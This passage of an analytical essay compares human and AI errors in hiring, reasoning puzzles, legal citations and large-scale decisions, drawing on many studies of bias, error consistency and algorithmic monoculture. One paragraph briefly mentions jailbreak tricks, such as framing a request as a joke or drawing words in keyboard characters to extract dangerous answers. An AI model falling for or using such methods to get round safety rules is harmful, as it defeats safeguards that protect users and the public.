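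VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises a similar test on five language models. The researchers created about 361,000 résumés with random qualifications and names, then had the models score them from 0 to 100. Compared with white men with the same qualifications, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black men 0.30 points lower, white women 0.22 points higher and Black women 0.38 points higher. All five models favoured women, and most marked down Black men. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias would lower a Black man's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points and raise a Black woman's by 1.7.

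The penalty for Black men looks like an old bias, since employers also penalise Black names. The test of employers would not lead us to expect the preference for Black women over white men, so that part may be new. But a reply from a company and a score out of 100 are different outcomes, and the jobs were different too, so comparing 1.4 points with 2.1 doesn't show that the models are less biased. The models are also several generations old.

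The comparison is closer when people and models assess the same applicants. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025) did this for the Inter-American Development Bank with 277 recruiters in Ecuador. Each recruiter filled ten vacancies, choosing each time between two candidates with roughly the same education, experience and age. In most pairs, the candidates differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether they were Venezuelan migrants.

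The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini make the same choices in three set-ups, each with 277 simulated recruiters. "Robots" received only the task. "Avatars" also had to impersonate a particular human recruiter, using details such as age, experience and personality scores. "Clones" did the same, but saw only the parts of the applications that their human counterpart had opened, and took the vacancies in the same order. Another 277 "Randomistas" chose at random.

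To compare them, Abril and colleagues placed every recruiter on a scale according to how readily they agreed with the majority of Robots. The chance of agreement on a given pair is

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(μ − β)))

where μ is the recruiter's position on the scale, β is the position at which agreement becomes a 50–50 matter, and α is how sharply agreement rises around that point. The average human was 1.77 standard deviations below the average Robot and only 0.30 above the average Randomista. A mixture of about 89 per cent Randomista and 11 per cent Robot came closest to the spread of human scores.

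In this experiment, impersonation narrowed the gap between the model and the humans only from 1.77 to 1.53, but giving the model the recruiter's view of the applications and order of work narrowed it to 0.80.

The model was clearly more consistent than the recruiters, but the recruiters' inconsistency doesn't make them fairer. Abril and colleagues suggest that choosing at random between equally good candidates can be fair, which seems right, but the scale only measures agreement with Robots. If the Robots' choices had nothing to do with gender, a recruiter who always picked the man would agree with them about half the time, and the scale couldn't distinguish that recruiter from one who chose at random. The scale doesn't measure how often recruiters are biased against any group, and because the candidates were matched, there is no right answer to check the choices against. So the experiment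 gives little support to a claim that the model's bias is new or old.

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment led from Monash University, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) also followed the applicants afterwards. They advertised real technology jobs in the United States and collected 1,019 recorded interviews. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters scored every interview on the same criteria. On average, the AI scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men, while the recruiters scored them 0.11 lower, though the recruiters' gap could be due to chance. The AI scored applicants from underrepresented racial minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic, 0.19 higher than other applicants, while the recruiters scored them 0.14 lower.

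Men were 59 per cent of the applicants whose interviews were scored. They made up 63 per cent of the recruiters' top quarter and 48 per cent of the AI's, so the AI's top quarter matched the pool less closely. Whether this was a bias in favour of women depends on who the better applicants were. About a year after people applied, the researchers looked them up on LinkedIn whatever their scores, which largely avoids the selective labels problem. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job, left unemployment or reached a senior position.

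This makes it harder to dismiss the AI's ranking as mere prejudice, but it doesn't prove that the gap between men and women was right. A tool can predict better overall and still be wrong about one group, and careers also depend on other employers' biases. The conditions also weren't quite the same, because the AI worked from transcripts while the recruiters watched or listened to the interviews. Having some recruiters read only transcripts would have helped separate the effect of the judge from the effect of a face or voice.

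The results can also be used to run the test in reverse, replacing the human with an AI. Some human errors disappeared. The recruiters' scores drifted with the time of day, and their rating of the first answer influenced their ratings of the rest. They also bunched their scores so tightly that the cut-off for the top tenth was the same as for the top quarter. The AI's scores stayed stable through the day and were more spread out.

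A comparison of scores leaves out applicants who dropped out before being scored. Of the applicants invited to record an interview, 40 per cent completed it, compared with 68 per cent of those invited to a live one. Telling applicants that an AI would assess them made little difference to how many finished, so the recorded format seems to account for most of the gap.

Researchers can be sure of the right answer if they build the task themselves. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a game from psychology in which the player recommends people for 40 jobs in a fictional city. Each job has one applicant from each of four invented villages. Every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success, so the village is irrelevant, but the player doesn't know this and sees only the chosen applicant's result.

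The researchers grouped the jobs into four kinds and measured how far each village ended up in its own kind of job:

segregation = 2 − average entropy of the villages

A village's entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures how widely its hires are spread over the four kinds of job, where *p* is the share in each. Entropy is 2 when the hires are spread evenly and 0 when they are all in one kind of job, so the segregation score runs from 0 for an even spread to 2 for a single kind. Choosing at random gives a score of about 0.25, because 40 hires rarely spread out perfectly. The 200 people in the human benchmark scored 0.84 on average and the frontier models scored 1.39, about 65 per cent higher. The models' score was nearly twice as far above the random score as the people's.

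People and models seem to go wrong in the same way. If an applicant from one village does well as a doctor, the player keeps choosing applicants from that village for similar jobs and never learns that those from other villages would have done just as well. By the substitution test, this bias isn't new in kind, because people given the same game show it too. The models showed it considerably more, and newer and larger ones tended to be worse. Wu and colleagues call it a new kind of bias in language models, and it is new compared with the prejudices that models absorb from their training text. The human players were online workers, so professional recruiters might have done better or worse.

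The models were also poor at spotting real differences between villages. In another version of the game, the villages did differ in how well they suited each job. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best village for a job only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

Asking the models to be fair sometimes helped, but offering them bonus points in the game for hiring from villages they had used less often for that kind of job helped much more. With that bonus, almost all of the models except Gemini segregated less than people offered the same bonus.

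## Whether humans and machines make the same kind of error

A clerk and a program can have the same error rate but get different claims wrong. The clerk might make mistakes on long, complicated claims, and the program on claims with crossings-out. A check that catches the clerk's mistakes could therefore miss most of the program's, and comparing error rates would not reveal this.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that people and machines usually make different kinds of errors. They think AI errors stand out more for their weirdness than for their frequency or severity. People's mistakes cluster at the edge of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to not understanding. A language model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim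 that cabbages eat goats, and its answers sound equally confident in both cases.

Many safeguards are designed for the mistakes people make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none is left inside the patient. Rotating AI programs would not help, because they don't get tired. Schneier and Sanders therefore want new safeguards for AI errors, including some that people would not tolerate, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words.

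They also admit that people share some of the models' odd behavior. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, but pollsters know that it changes people's answers too. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending that the request is a joke, would also work on a person. Others wouldn't, such as one group's method of getting models to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of keyboard characters.

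Decent evidence supported their view of clustering at the time. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 problems from an international school mathematics test to both people and ChatGPT 3.5. The model got 82 per cent right and the people 67 per cent, but the model did worse than people on the problems that people found easy. The number of people who failed a problem did not help predict whether the model would fail it. But ChatGPT 3.5 was already old when the paper was published, and Dreyfuss and Raux did not present it as representative of the best models.

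### Measuring whether errors coincide

Geirhos and colleagues introduced a measure for this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares people with image-recognition networks. They call it error consistency, and it uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two decision-makers "agree" on a case here if both get it right or both get it wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were independent.

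Suppose a clerk and a program decide the same 100 claims and each gets 80 right. If their errors are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of claims and both to be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so we would expect them to agree on 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 70 per cent, κ is 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. If they agree on 90 per cent, κ is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69.

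The clerk and the program are each 80 per cent accurate in both cases, but the substitution test gives very different results. When they agree 70 per cent of the time, the clerk makes only 5 of the program's 20 errors, barely more than the 4 we would expect by chance. When they agree 90 per cent of the time, the clerk makes 15 of them.

A low κ between a person and a machine is easy to over-interpret, because people don't agree perfectly with each other either. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group shapes, compared ten people in pairs. κ averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models on images unlike those in the models' training data, and concludes that the two still behave very differently. The tasks differ, so we can't compare these numbers directly. But a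 κ of 0.2 between a clerk and a program is hard to interpret without also comparing the clerk with other clerks.

Another problem is that κ is lower when one side is much more accurate, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows. Suppose the clerk still gets 20 claims wrong, but the program gets only two wrong, both of which the clerk also gets wrong. κ is then only about 0.15, the highest value possible with these accuracies, even though a human made every error the program made. When the machine is far more accurate, it is better to measure the share of its errors that a human also makes.

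Machines also differ from one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, an image model called SigLIP was more accurate than the people tested, but the items it got right correlated only 0.53 with the items people found easy. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correlation was 0.81. So even for one task, there may be no general answer to whether machines err like humans.

Finally, κ compares which cases go wrong, not how they go wrong. If a clerk and a program both miscalculate the discount in a case, κ counts that as agreement, even if the clerk is wrong by one pound and the program awards four million.

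### Two comparisons of reasoning errors

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events. Most of the models had open weights, and four were available only through an online service. In a typical question, a bowl of soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the respondent has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove.

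People got only 71 per cent of the questions right. Their answers changed with details that should make no difference. 79 per cent correctly answered that coffee on the table would cool down, but fewer than 1 per cent did so when the question replaced the coffee with stew. Similar changes also led the models to make mistakes. The researchers sorted the questions into 22 groups by topic and format, and people and a small model called Gemma 4 12B mostly did badly on the same groups (a correlation of 0.89). That model matched people best out of all 46, so the figure overstates how closely models in general match people. The match was also weaker for individual questions, though it held across the models.

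The errors weren't just lapses of attention. When the researchers repeated questions that people in a second group had got wrong, those people tended to make the same mistakes and then wrote justifications for them. This undermines the idea that human errors come with signs of doubt, at least for questions that look easy.

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the source of the resemblance inside the models. They switched off the components that responded most to incidental content, such as whether the food was coffee or stew. This made the models' answers much less like people's than switching off the components that tracked the abstract relationship did. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on matching patterns. The experiment is good evidence about the models, but the conclusion about people is more of an inference because the researchers couldn't run the same test on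 them.

The most accurate models were less human-like. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent right and GPT-5.2 got 87 per cent, largely by avoiding mistakes that people often make. The questions were about soup, so these scores don't justify replacing people in other kinds of work.

This study leaves almost no room for weird errors, though. Each question has two possible answers, so everyone who gets it wrong gives the same wrong answer. A model that would have given a bizarre answer, such as that the soup turns into a goat, can only choose "warmer".

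LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 collection, to which solvers can give any answer. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers compared existing answers from more than 1,700 people with those of two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort, which made four set-ups in all. People solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles on one attempt, and the four set-ups solved between 25 and 81 per cent.

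To find out how an answer had gone wrong, they started with a short program that solved the puzzle correctly. A language model suggested small edits, and they kept an edit only if the altered program produced the wrong answer somebody had given. In one puzzle, for example, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. A program that picks the rightmost shape instead produced the most frequent wrong answer. That rule fits the first two examples and fails on the third, so people who gave this answer had probably settled on a rule too early.

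| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Right operation, but based on the wrong feature (the most common error) | 45% of explained errors | 43–64% |
| Rules that fit only some examples: do they fit the first ones more often than the last? | Yes, 41% against 17% | Clearly in only one of the four set-ups, 36% against 22% |
| Added an arithmetic step that didn't belong | About 5% | 10–16% |
| Left out a drawing or colouring step | About 12% | 2–9% |

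The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine ones. Given one of each from the same puzzle, the classifiers picked out the machine's error about 65 to 69 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They were right 68 to 77 per cent of the time with the two set-ups that were less accurate than people, but only 57 to 63 per cent with the two that were more accurate, which was not reliably better than guessing. The more accurate set-ups also made fewer errors, so the classifiers had less data to learn from and may have missed a difference.

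These results seem to conflict with Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that better models are less human-like. But Studdiford and Lupyan measured which questions go wrong, while the classifiers looked at the form of the error. LeGris and colleagues also checked which puzzles went wrong, and there people and models differed a good deal. The correlation between a puzzle's difficulty for people and for each set-up was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between one set-up and another. (That models fail together matters for the scale of the harm, a separate question.)

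With these puzzles, a model often makes the sort of mistake a person would make, but on one that a person would usually have solved. This is far less alien than claiming that cabbages eat goats. The answer to the substitution test is still "no", because the test is whether a person would have made the same error in the same circumstances.

We should be careful about extending this to other work. LeGris and colleagues' method explained only about half of the wrong answers, and we would expect any truly bizarre ones to be in the other half. They had also removed near misses and answers that merely copied a grid. Both studies used members of the public, and neither tested professional work, long documents or the recall of facts. The solver had everything necessary on the screen, so it had no reason to make up a source.

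### Errors that get past the reviewer

The kind of error can matter more than the error rate when somebody checks the work. The share of cases that end up wrong is

escaped errors = error rate × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

Suppose humans err in 2 per cent of cases and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those errors. An AI errs in only 1 per cent, but its errors look different, and the same reviewers catch 40 per cent. Over 10,000 cases:

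| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 200 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 180 | 40 |
| Errors that slip through | 20 (0.2%) | 60 (0.6%) |

The AI makes half as many errors as the humans but does three times as much damage. To be as safe, it would have to cut its error rate to a third of one per cent, or its reviewers would have to catch 80 per cent of its errors. These numbers are invented, and the AI could be the safer one if its errors were easier to spot. But anyone who replaces a clerk with a program because it makes fewer mistakes should find out how many mistakes remain after review.

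Weird errors are sometimes very easy for a reviewer to spot. Dreyfuss and Raux showed people real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. Among equally useless answers, those further from what a sensible person might have said damaged people's trust more. The dangerous errors are the ones that a human wouldn't make but that look like ordinary, competent work.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on how well an answer read and accepted well-written errors as credible. The study doesn't show whether they would have caught more errors in human work, but it makes it plausible that people catch few fluent mistakes.

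### Invented legal citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions by the parties' names and the volume and page where each decision appears. When asked for supporting cases, a language model sometimes produces one that never existed, with a convincing name, a page number and even quotations. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six such cases from ChatGPT (Reuters, *New York lawyers sanctioned for using fake ChatGPT cases in legal brief*, 2023).

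Lawyers made plenty of citation errors before language models were in use. They misquoted judgments, gave the wrong page, and claimed that cases supported them when they didn't. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that a Princeton team ran its AI citation checker on appeal briefs from that period and found more than ten typing errors in citations that the human authors had missed. Such errors could support the view in Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) that judges have always dealt with misquotation and misrepresentation, and that AI has mainly increased the volume.

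The number of recorded cases has increased. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI (2026). These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble, and courts have become better at noticing fabricated material. The database also leaves out fake citations that have nothing to do with AI, so it isn't evidence that humans never produced them.

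The database suggests that more than the volume of errors is new. A Daily Journal tally of 806 decisions found fabricated material in 611, misrepresented rulings in 336 and false quotations in 222. The last two are old kinds of error, and the fabricated material often appeared alongside them.

The clearest account of the difference between human and machine errors is a ruling by a federal magistrate judge in New York, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). In deciding whether a lawyer's citations were fabricated, the judge did not count those with a wrong page or case name, or even those that completely misdescribed a real case on the same topic. He counted only cases that nobody could find by name, or whose citations led to something irrelevant. He saw only two plausible sources for these, a person who had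 deliberately made them up or an AI system. The lawyer had said that she worked alone, and the judge concluded that she had used AI and fined her $2,500.

An honest lawyer working without AI might cite the wrong page or misread a ruling, but she would hardly ever cite a case that doesn't exist, because she has to find a case before she can cite it. A human could invent a citation to commit fraud, but that would be a different error with a different cause. The AI's invented citation therefore looks like a new kind of error. A court could check this by running a few thousand citations from before ChatGPT through a checker to see whether the cases exist.

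The lawyer also made a second, older kind of error by filing the brief without reading the cases. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases in a brief didn't exist. The lawyer had put it through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge held he would have broken the rules by submitting cases without reading them, even if she fully believed his explanation. His client lost by default. Lawyers surely skipped this step before AI too, but they mostly got away with it because a citation from a colleague or a textbook nearly always led to a real case.

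Existing review habits seem to catch invented citations poorly. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case from December 2025 in which a partner used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief and relied on other partners to review it. They reviewed it, but the lead lawyer didn't regard checking the cases as part of his final review. The other side discovered the invented case, and the court fined the firm and the partner a total of $60,000. Charlotin also lists a case that reached Georgia's highest court in which both a prosecutor and a judge had relied on AI-made citations, so the lower court had added to the problem when it should have been the last safeguard.

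Using the tool that made such errors to correct them is also risky. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

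This evidence only partly supports what Schneier and Sanders say about safeguards. Reading a brief to see whether it makes sense won't expose a fake case because, as Charlotin points out in the same article, no lawyer knows every past case and the only way to know that one exists is to look it up. But searching works extremely well. The best version of the Princeton checker caught all of the nonexistent cases in its test, but only 83 per cent of misquotations and 84 per cent of misrepresented rulings. These figures don't show how often it raised a false alarm. The new error is therefore harder than the old ones to catch by reading but easier to catch by searching. The right response is to look up every cited case, an old safeguard that lawyers had been free to neglect.

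Courts have begun to insist that lawyers check their citations. One American state has changed its court rules to require filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Judges are also learning to recognise other warning signs. In one case, a brief still contained the chatbot's line introducing a more coherent version of the text (Greenberg Traurig, *Three Strikes And You’re Out*, 2026). But a required check still takes time. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports on a Delaware lawyer who received a brief with invented authorities at the last minute. He took responsibility for its errors, which was admirable but did not help to catch them.

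### How broadly to describe an error

Whether a human would have made "the same error" depends on how we describe it. For an invented citation, the options include:

| Description | Would a careful lawyer have done it without AI? |
|---|---|
| The brief contained a mistake | Yes, all the time |
| A citation was wrong | Yes, fairly often |
| The cited case does not exist | Hardly ever |
| The brief cited this particular nonexistent case, with this page number | Almost certainly not |

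Every error is old under the first description and new under the last, even a human's typing error, because nobody has made exactly that one before. In both cases we know the answer before looking at the facts, so the test can't separate new errors from old ones.

People who have to defend an AI error tend to describe it broadly. The lawyer in the New York case told the court that citation errors "are not uncommon in complex litigation", which is true of that broad category. In a foreclosure appeal summarised in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the side that filed papers with 23 fake citations attributed the nonexistent cases to citation or formatting errors. Critics of AI can instead describe an error in so much detail that no human error would match.

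The word "hallucination" causes similar trouble. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a study of specialised legal research tools, counts answers that include false statements, so a real case with a wrong description qualifies. UNC Law Library cites its finding that such tools hallucinate 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Someone who takes this to mean that they invent cases at that rate is using the figure for a much broader error to measure a narrower one. (The tools have also changed since.)

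A good description groups errors that have the same cause and that the same check would catch. A wrong page number in a citation comes from a typing mistake, and a search by name finds the real case. A misrepresented ruling comes from careless or dishonest reading, and somebody has to read the case to notice. An invented case comes from a model producing plausible text, and a search by name finds nothing. Calling all three "citation errors" hides the causes and checks that a court would need to know to prevent them.

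The cause can be hard to establish. A lawyer facing discipline before the Fourth Circuit (2026) said that one of his nonexistent cases was a genuine mix-up, because he had meant a different case involving a company of the same name. If that is true, an old error produced something that looks exactly like a new one. It is therefore risky to classify an error by its appearance alone, and the New York judge was right to ask for a full account of how the lawyer had drafted her briefs. (She didn't provide one.)

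The puzzle study shows that the answer can also depend on how finely errors are described. LeGris and colleagues sorted errors into eight broad categories and found that the most common category was the same for people and models, but the individual steps differed, for example in the models' extra arithmetic. Both results are correct. The broad one is more useful to a psychologist studying whether people and models take similar shortcuts, and the detailed one to a teacher checking whether a pupil's homework came from a machine.

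The test can be answered with an estimate of how many people would have made the error, rather than a forced yes or no. Dreyfuss and Raux took this approach to the parenting chatbot, asking what share of reasonable people would have misunderstood a question the way it did. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Explaining where in the car to install the seat and naming the best brand of baby food are equally useless answers, but a distracted friend might have given the first, and hardly any friend would have given the second. Both answers would be classed as irrelevant, so estimating the share of people who would have made each mistake is more informative.

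## Whether the same error does more harm when a machine makes it

The test applies to one decision at a time, but a council that buys a program will use it to make thousands. Even if a clerk would have made the same error in each case, the test can leave out most of the harm.

Some of this is just multiplication:

total harm = number of decisions × error rate × harm per error

An office that decides 1,000 claims and gets 2 per cent of them wrong makes 20 errors. A program that decides 100,000 claims with half the office's error rate makes 1,000 errors, fifty times as many.

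That comparison is a bit unfair, though. If the program took over from a hundred such offices, their clerks would have made 2,000 errors in total, so the program has halved the number. Volume counts against a machine only when it makes decisions that nobody would have made otherwise. This happens a lot, because programs lower the cost of each decision. A council that could afford to recheck only 1,000 discounts a year may recheck all 100,000 once it costs almost nothing. Nearly all of the program's errors are then extra, and the council has to weigh them against whatever the additional checks achieve.

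### Errors that arrive together

Two systems can make the same number of errors on average and still differ in how those errors are spread. For *n* decisions with an error rate of *p*, the variance of the number of errors is

variance = n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·r]

where *r* is the correlation between errors on any two decisions. It is 0 if an error on one claim tells us nothing about the next, and 1 if the program gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. With 10,000 decisions and a 1 per cent error rate, the average is 100 errors whatever *r* is. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance, and a rough guide to how far a typical month falls from the average) changes enormously:

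| Correlation between errors (r) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 10 errors |
| 0.001 | about 33 |
| 0.01 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | about 315 |

A correlation of 0.001 between errors is far too weak to notice by comparing two decisions. But 10,000 decisions form about 50 million pairs, so the same correlation more than triples the spread in the total number of errors.

An average of 100 errors a month with a standard deviation of 315 means many months with few errors and an occasional month with very many, because no month can have fewer than zero. For example, if one month in eleven brings 1,100 errors and the other ten bring none, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 316. A faulty update to a shared program could produce that pattern. Clerks at forty councils would be unlikely to, because one clerk's bad month mostly affects only that clerk's work.

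This affects the expected harm only if the damage from one error depends on the others. For example, an appeals desk that can handle 150 complaints a month copes easily with 100, but needs more than seven months to get through 1,100. Some errors also do little harm alone but more when they happen together. Lung and Carlson (2026) recount in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, because the dead traffic lights confused them. Other drivers can steer round one stalled car more easily than a fleet of them.

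One advantage of clustering is that somebody usually notices the errors. A council that wrongly refuses 1,100 people in a month will hear about it, whereas wrongly refusing 100 a month could go on unnoticed for years.

### The applicant whom everyone rejects

Correlated errors can also fall on the same person repeatedly. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a fifth of the qualified people who apply. If they err independently, a qualified person who applies to all ten has about a one in ten million chance of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same program and cut-off, the chance is one in five. Qualified applicants to all ten average two wrongful rejections either way, so comparing error rates would show no difference.

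Researchers call this arrangement monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) attributes the most prominent objection to the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that the wrong lies in the repetition.

Suppose a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. Creel and Hellman think this is silly but wrongs nobody, because an employer has no duty to strangers to pick staff efficiently. (Rejecting people for their race is a different matter.) An applicant with brown laces can apply elsewhere. But if one screening program applies the shoelace rule across most of an industry, it shuts her out of an important part of life, and an arbitrary rule can't justify that. Even a sensible rule may not justify such wide exclusion. Creel and Hellman therefore want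 to break up the repetition, for instance by keeping several programs of about equal quality and choosing one at random for each decision.

This view is awkward for the substitution test. The manager and the program apply the same rule to the same shoelaces, so the test's answer is "yes", but on this view only the program's use of the rule is wrong.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared program needn't leave more people without work. Suppose ten employers have one vacancy each and twelve people apply. Two applicants will get no job however they are ranked, though monoculture may change which two. If a shared program ranks you second, the first employer hires the favourite and the next hires you. With ten different programs, each employer could have a different favourite, and you could come second on every list and get no job.

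That seems right for jobs, as long as the number of vacancies is fixed. It doesn't apply to the council tax discount, because the council has no fixed number of discounts to hand out. Refusing the widow doesn't free up a discount for anyone else, and a program that misreads her form will misread it in every town she moves to. Loans are somewhere in between. The argument about exclusion is therefore much stronger when a decision checks each person against a standard than when it shares out a limited number of places.

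### When a better program makes things worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) makes a different argument, that sharing a more accurate program can make decisions worse overall. In its model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in a random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a program that is available to both and more accurate than either recruiter. The paper proves that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy for the program that produces this result. At that level, each firm does better by using the program, whatever the other firm does, but the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their recruiters.

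When two firms use the same program to rank candidates, the second to hire must choose from whoever is left on the first firm's ranking. If the program has overrated one of them, the second firm repeats the mistake, whereas a separate recruiter would have assessed the candidates afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill, which may do better to fill one and rank the remaining candidates again the next day.

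A small example gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to any employer. Each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely from a recruiter and 0.46 times as likely from the program. (This is the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider.) A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the program does so 60 per cent of the time.

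| | Expected value of the two people hired |
|---|---|
| Both firms use their own recruiters | 4.483 |
| Both firms use the program | 4.472 |
| Both firms hire perfectly | 5 |

Neither firm wants to be the only one to go back to its recruiter, because its own expected hire would fall from 2.236 to 2.229. So both keep the program and get a slightly worse result, although each made a sensible choice. If the substitution test were run on one firm at a time, the program would pass at both.

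However, the loss is only about a quarter of one per cent, and it would disappear if the program put the best candidate first 61 per cent of the time. The theorem shows that a loss occurs at some level of accuracy, but not that real programs are likely to have that accuracy. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring model, also concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. For the council, the risk that some people will be rejected everywhere looks more serious than this loss.

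### How often language models err alike

Employers could avoid sharing a program by buying from different companies. That helps only if the companies' models make different mistakes, and several recent studies suggest they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

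They then simulated hiring with real résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job, which random ranking ignores. In another simulation, with a fixed number of vacancies, sending thirty applications instead of one made people about seven times as likely to find a job under random rankings, but only about twice as likely when every firm used the same model. By making persistence less useful, monoculture hurts unlucky applicants, but it also reduces the advantage of people with the time to apply everywhere.

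Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the source of the agreement. They had ten open models choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations, and tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model's preference were decided by a coin toss, about 1 per cent of candidates would be excluded. The models excluded 5.6 per cent of candidates before post-training and 17.3 per cent after it.

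Most of that rise was desirable, because the finished models paid more attention to qualifications and so agreed more about which candidates were better. But they also agreed more in their biases, especially about age. They excluded 20.1 per cent of the older candidates and 14.5 per cent of the younger ones. Bone and colleagues contrast this with the study of 108 large companies, in which discrimination by human employers varied widely between companies. An older applicant who meets one biased manager may find a fairer one elsewhere, but she is less likely to find a fairer model if nearly all of them have the same bias.

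This kind of agreement also makes a second model a poor reviewer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though for almost every question at least one of the fifteen gave the right answer.

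Decision-makers can fail together simply because some cases are hard, so all of these figures need a caveat. Suppose half the council's forms are easy and no program gets them wrong, while every program gets half of the difficult ones wrong. Each program errs on 25 per cent of forms, so we would expect two unrelated programs both to err on 6.25 per cent. They will actually both err on 12.5 per cent, because all their errors fall on the difficult half. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the questions that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for difficulty. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

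That doesn't settle it either, because Jo and colleagues had to infer which questions were hard from how many models got them wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the method will attribute their errors to the difficulty of the questions. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated. The resemblance appeared only after they added other companies' models to show what disagreement looked like.

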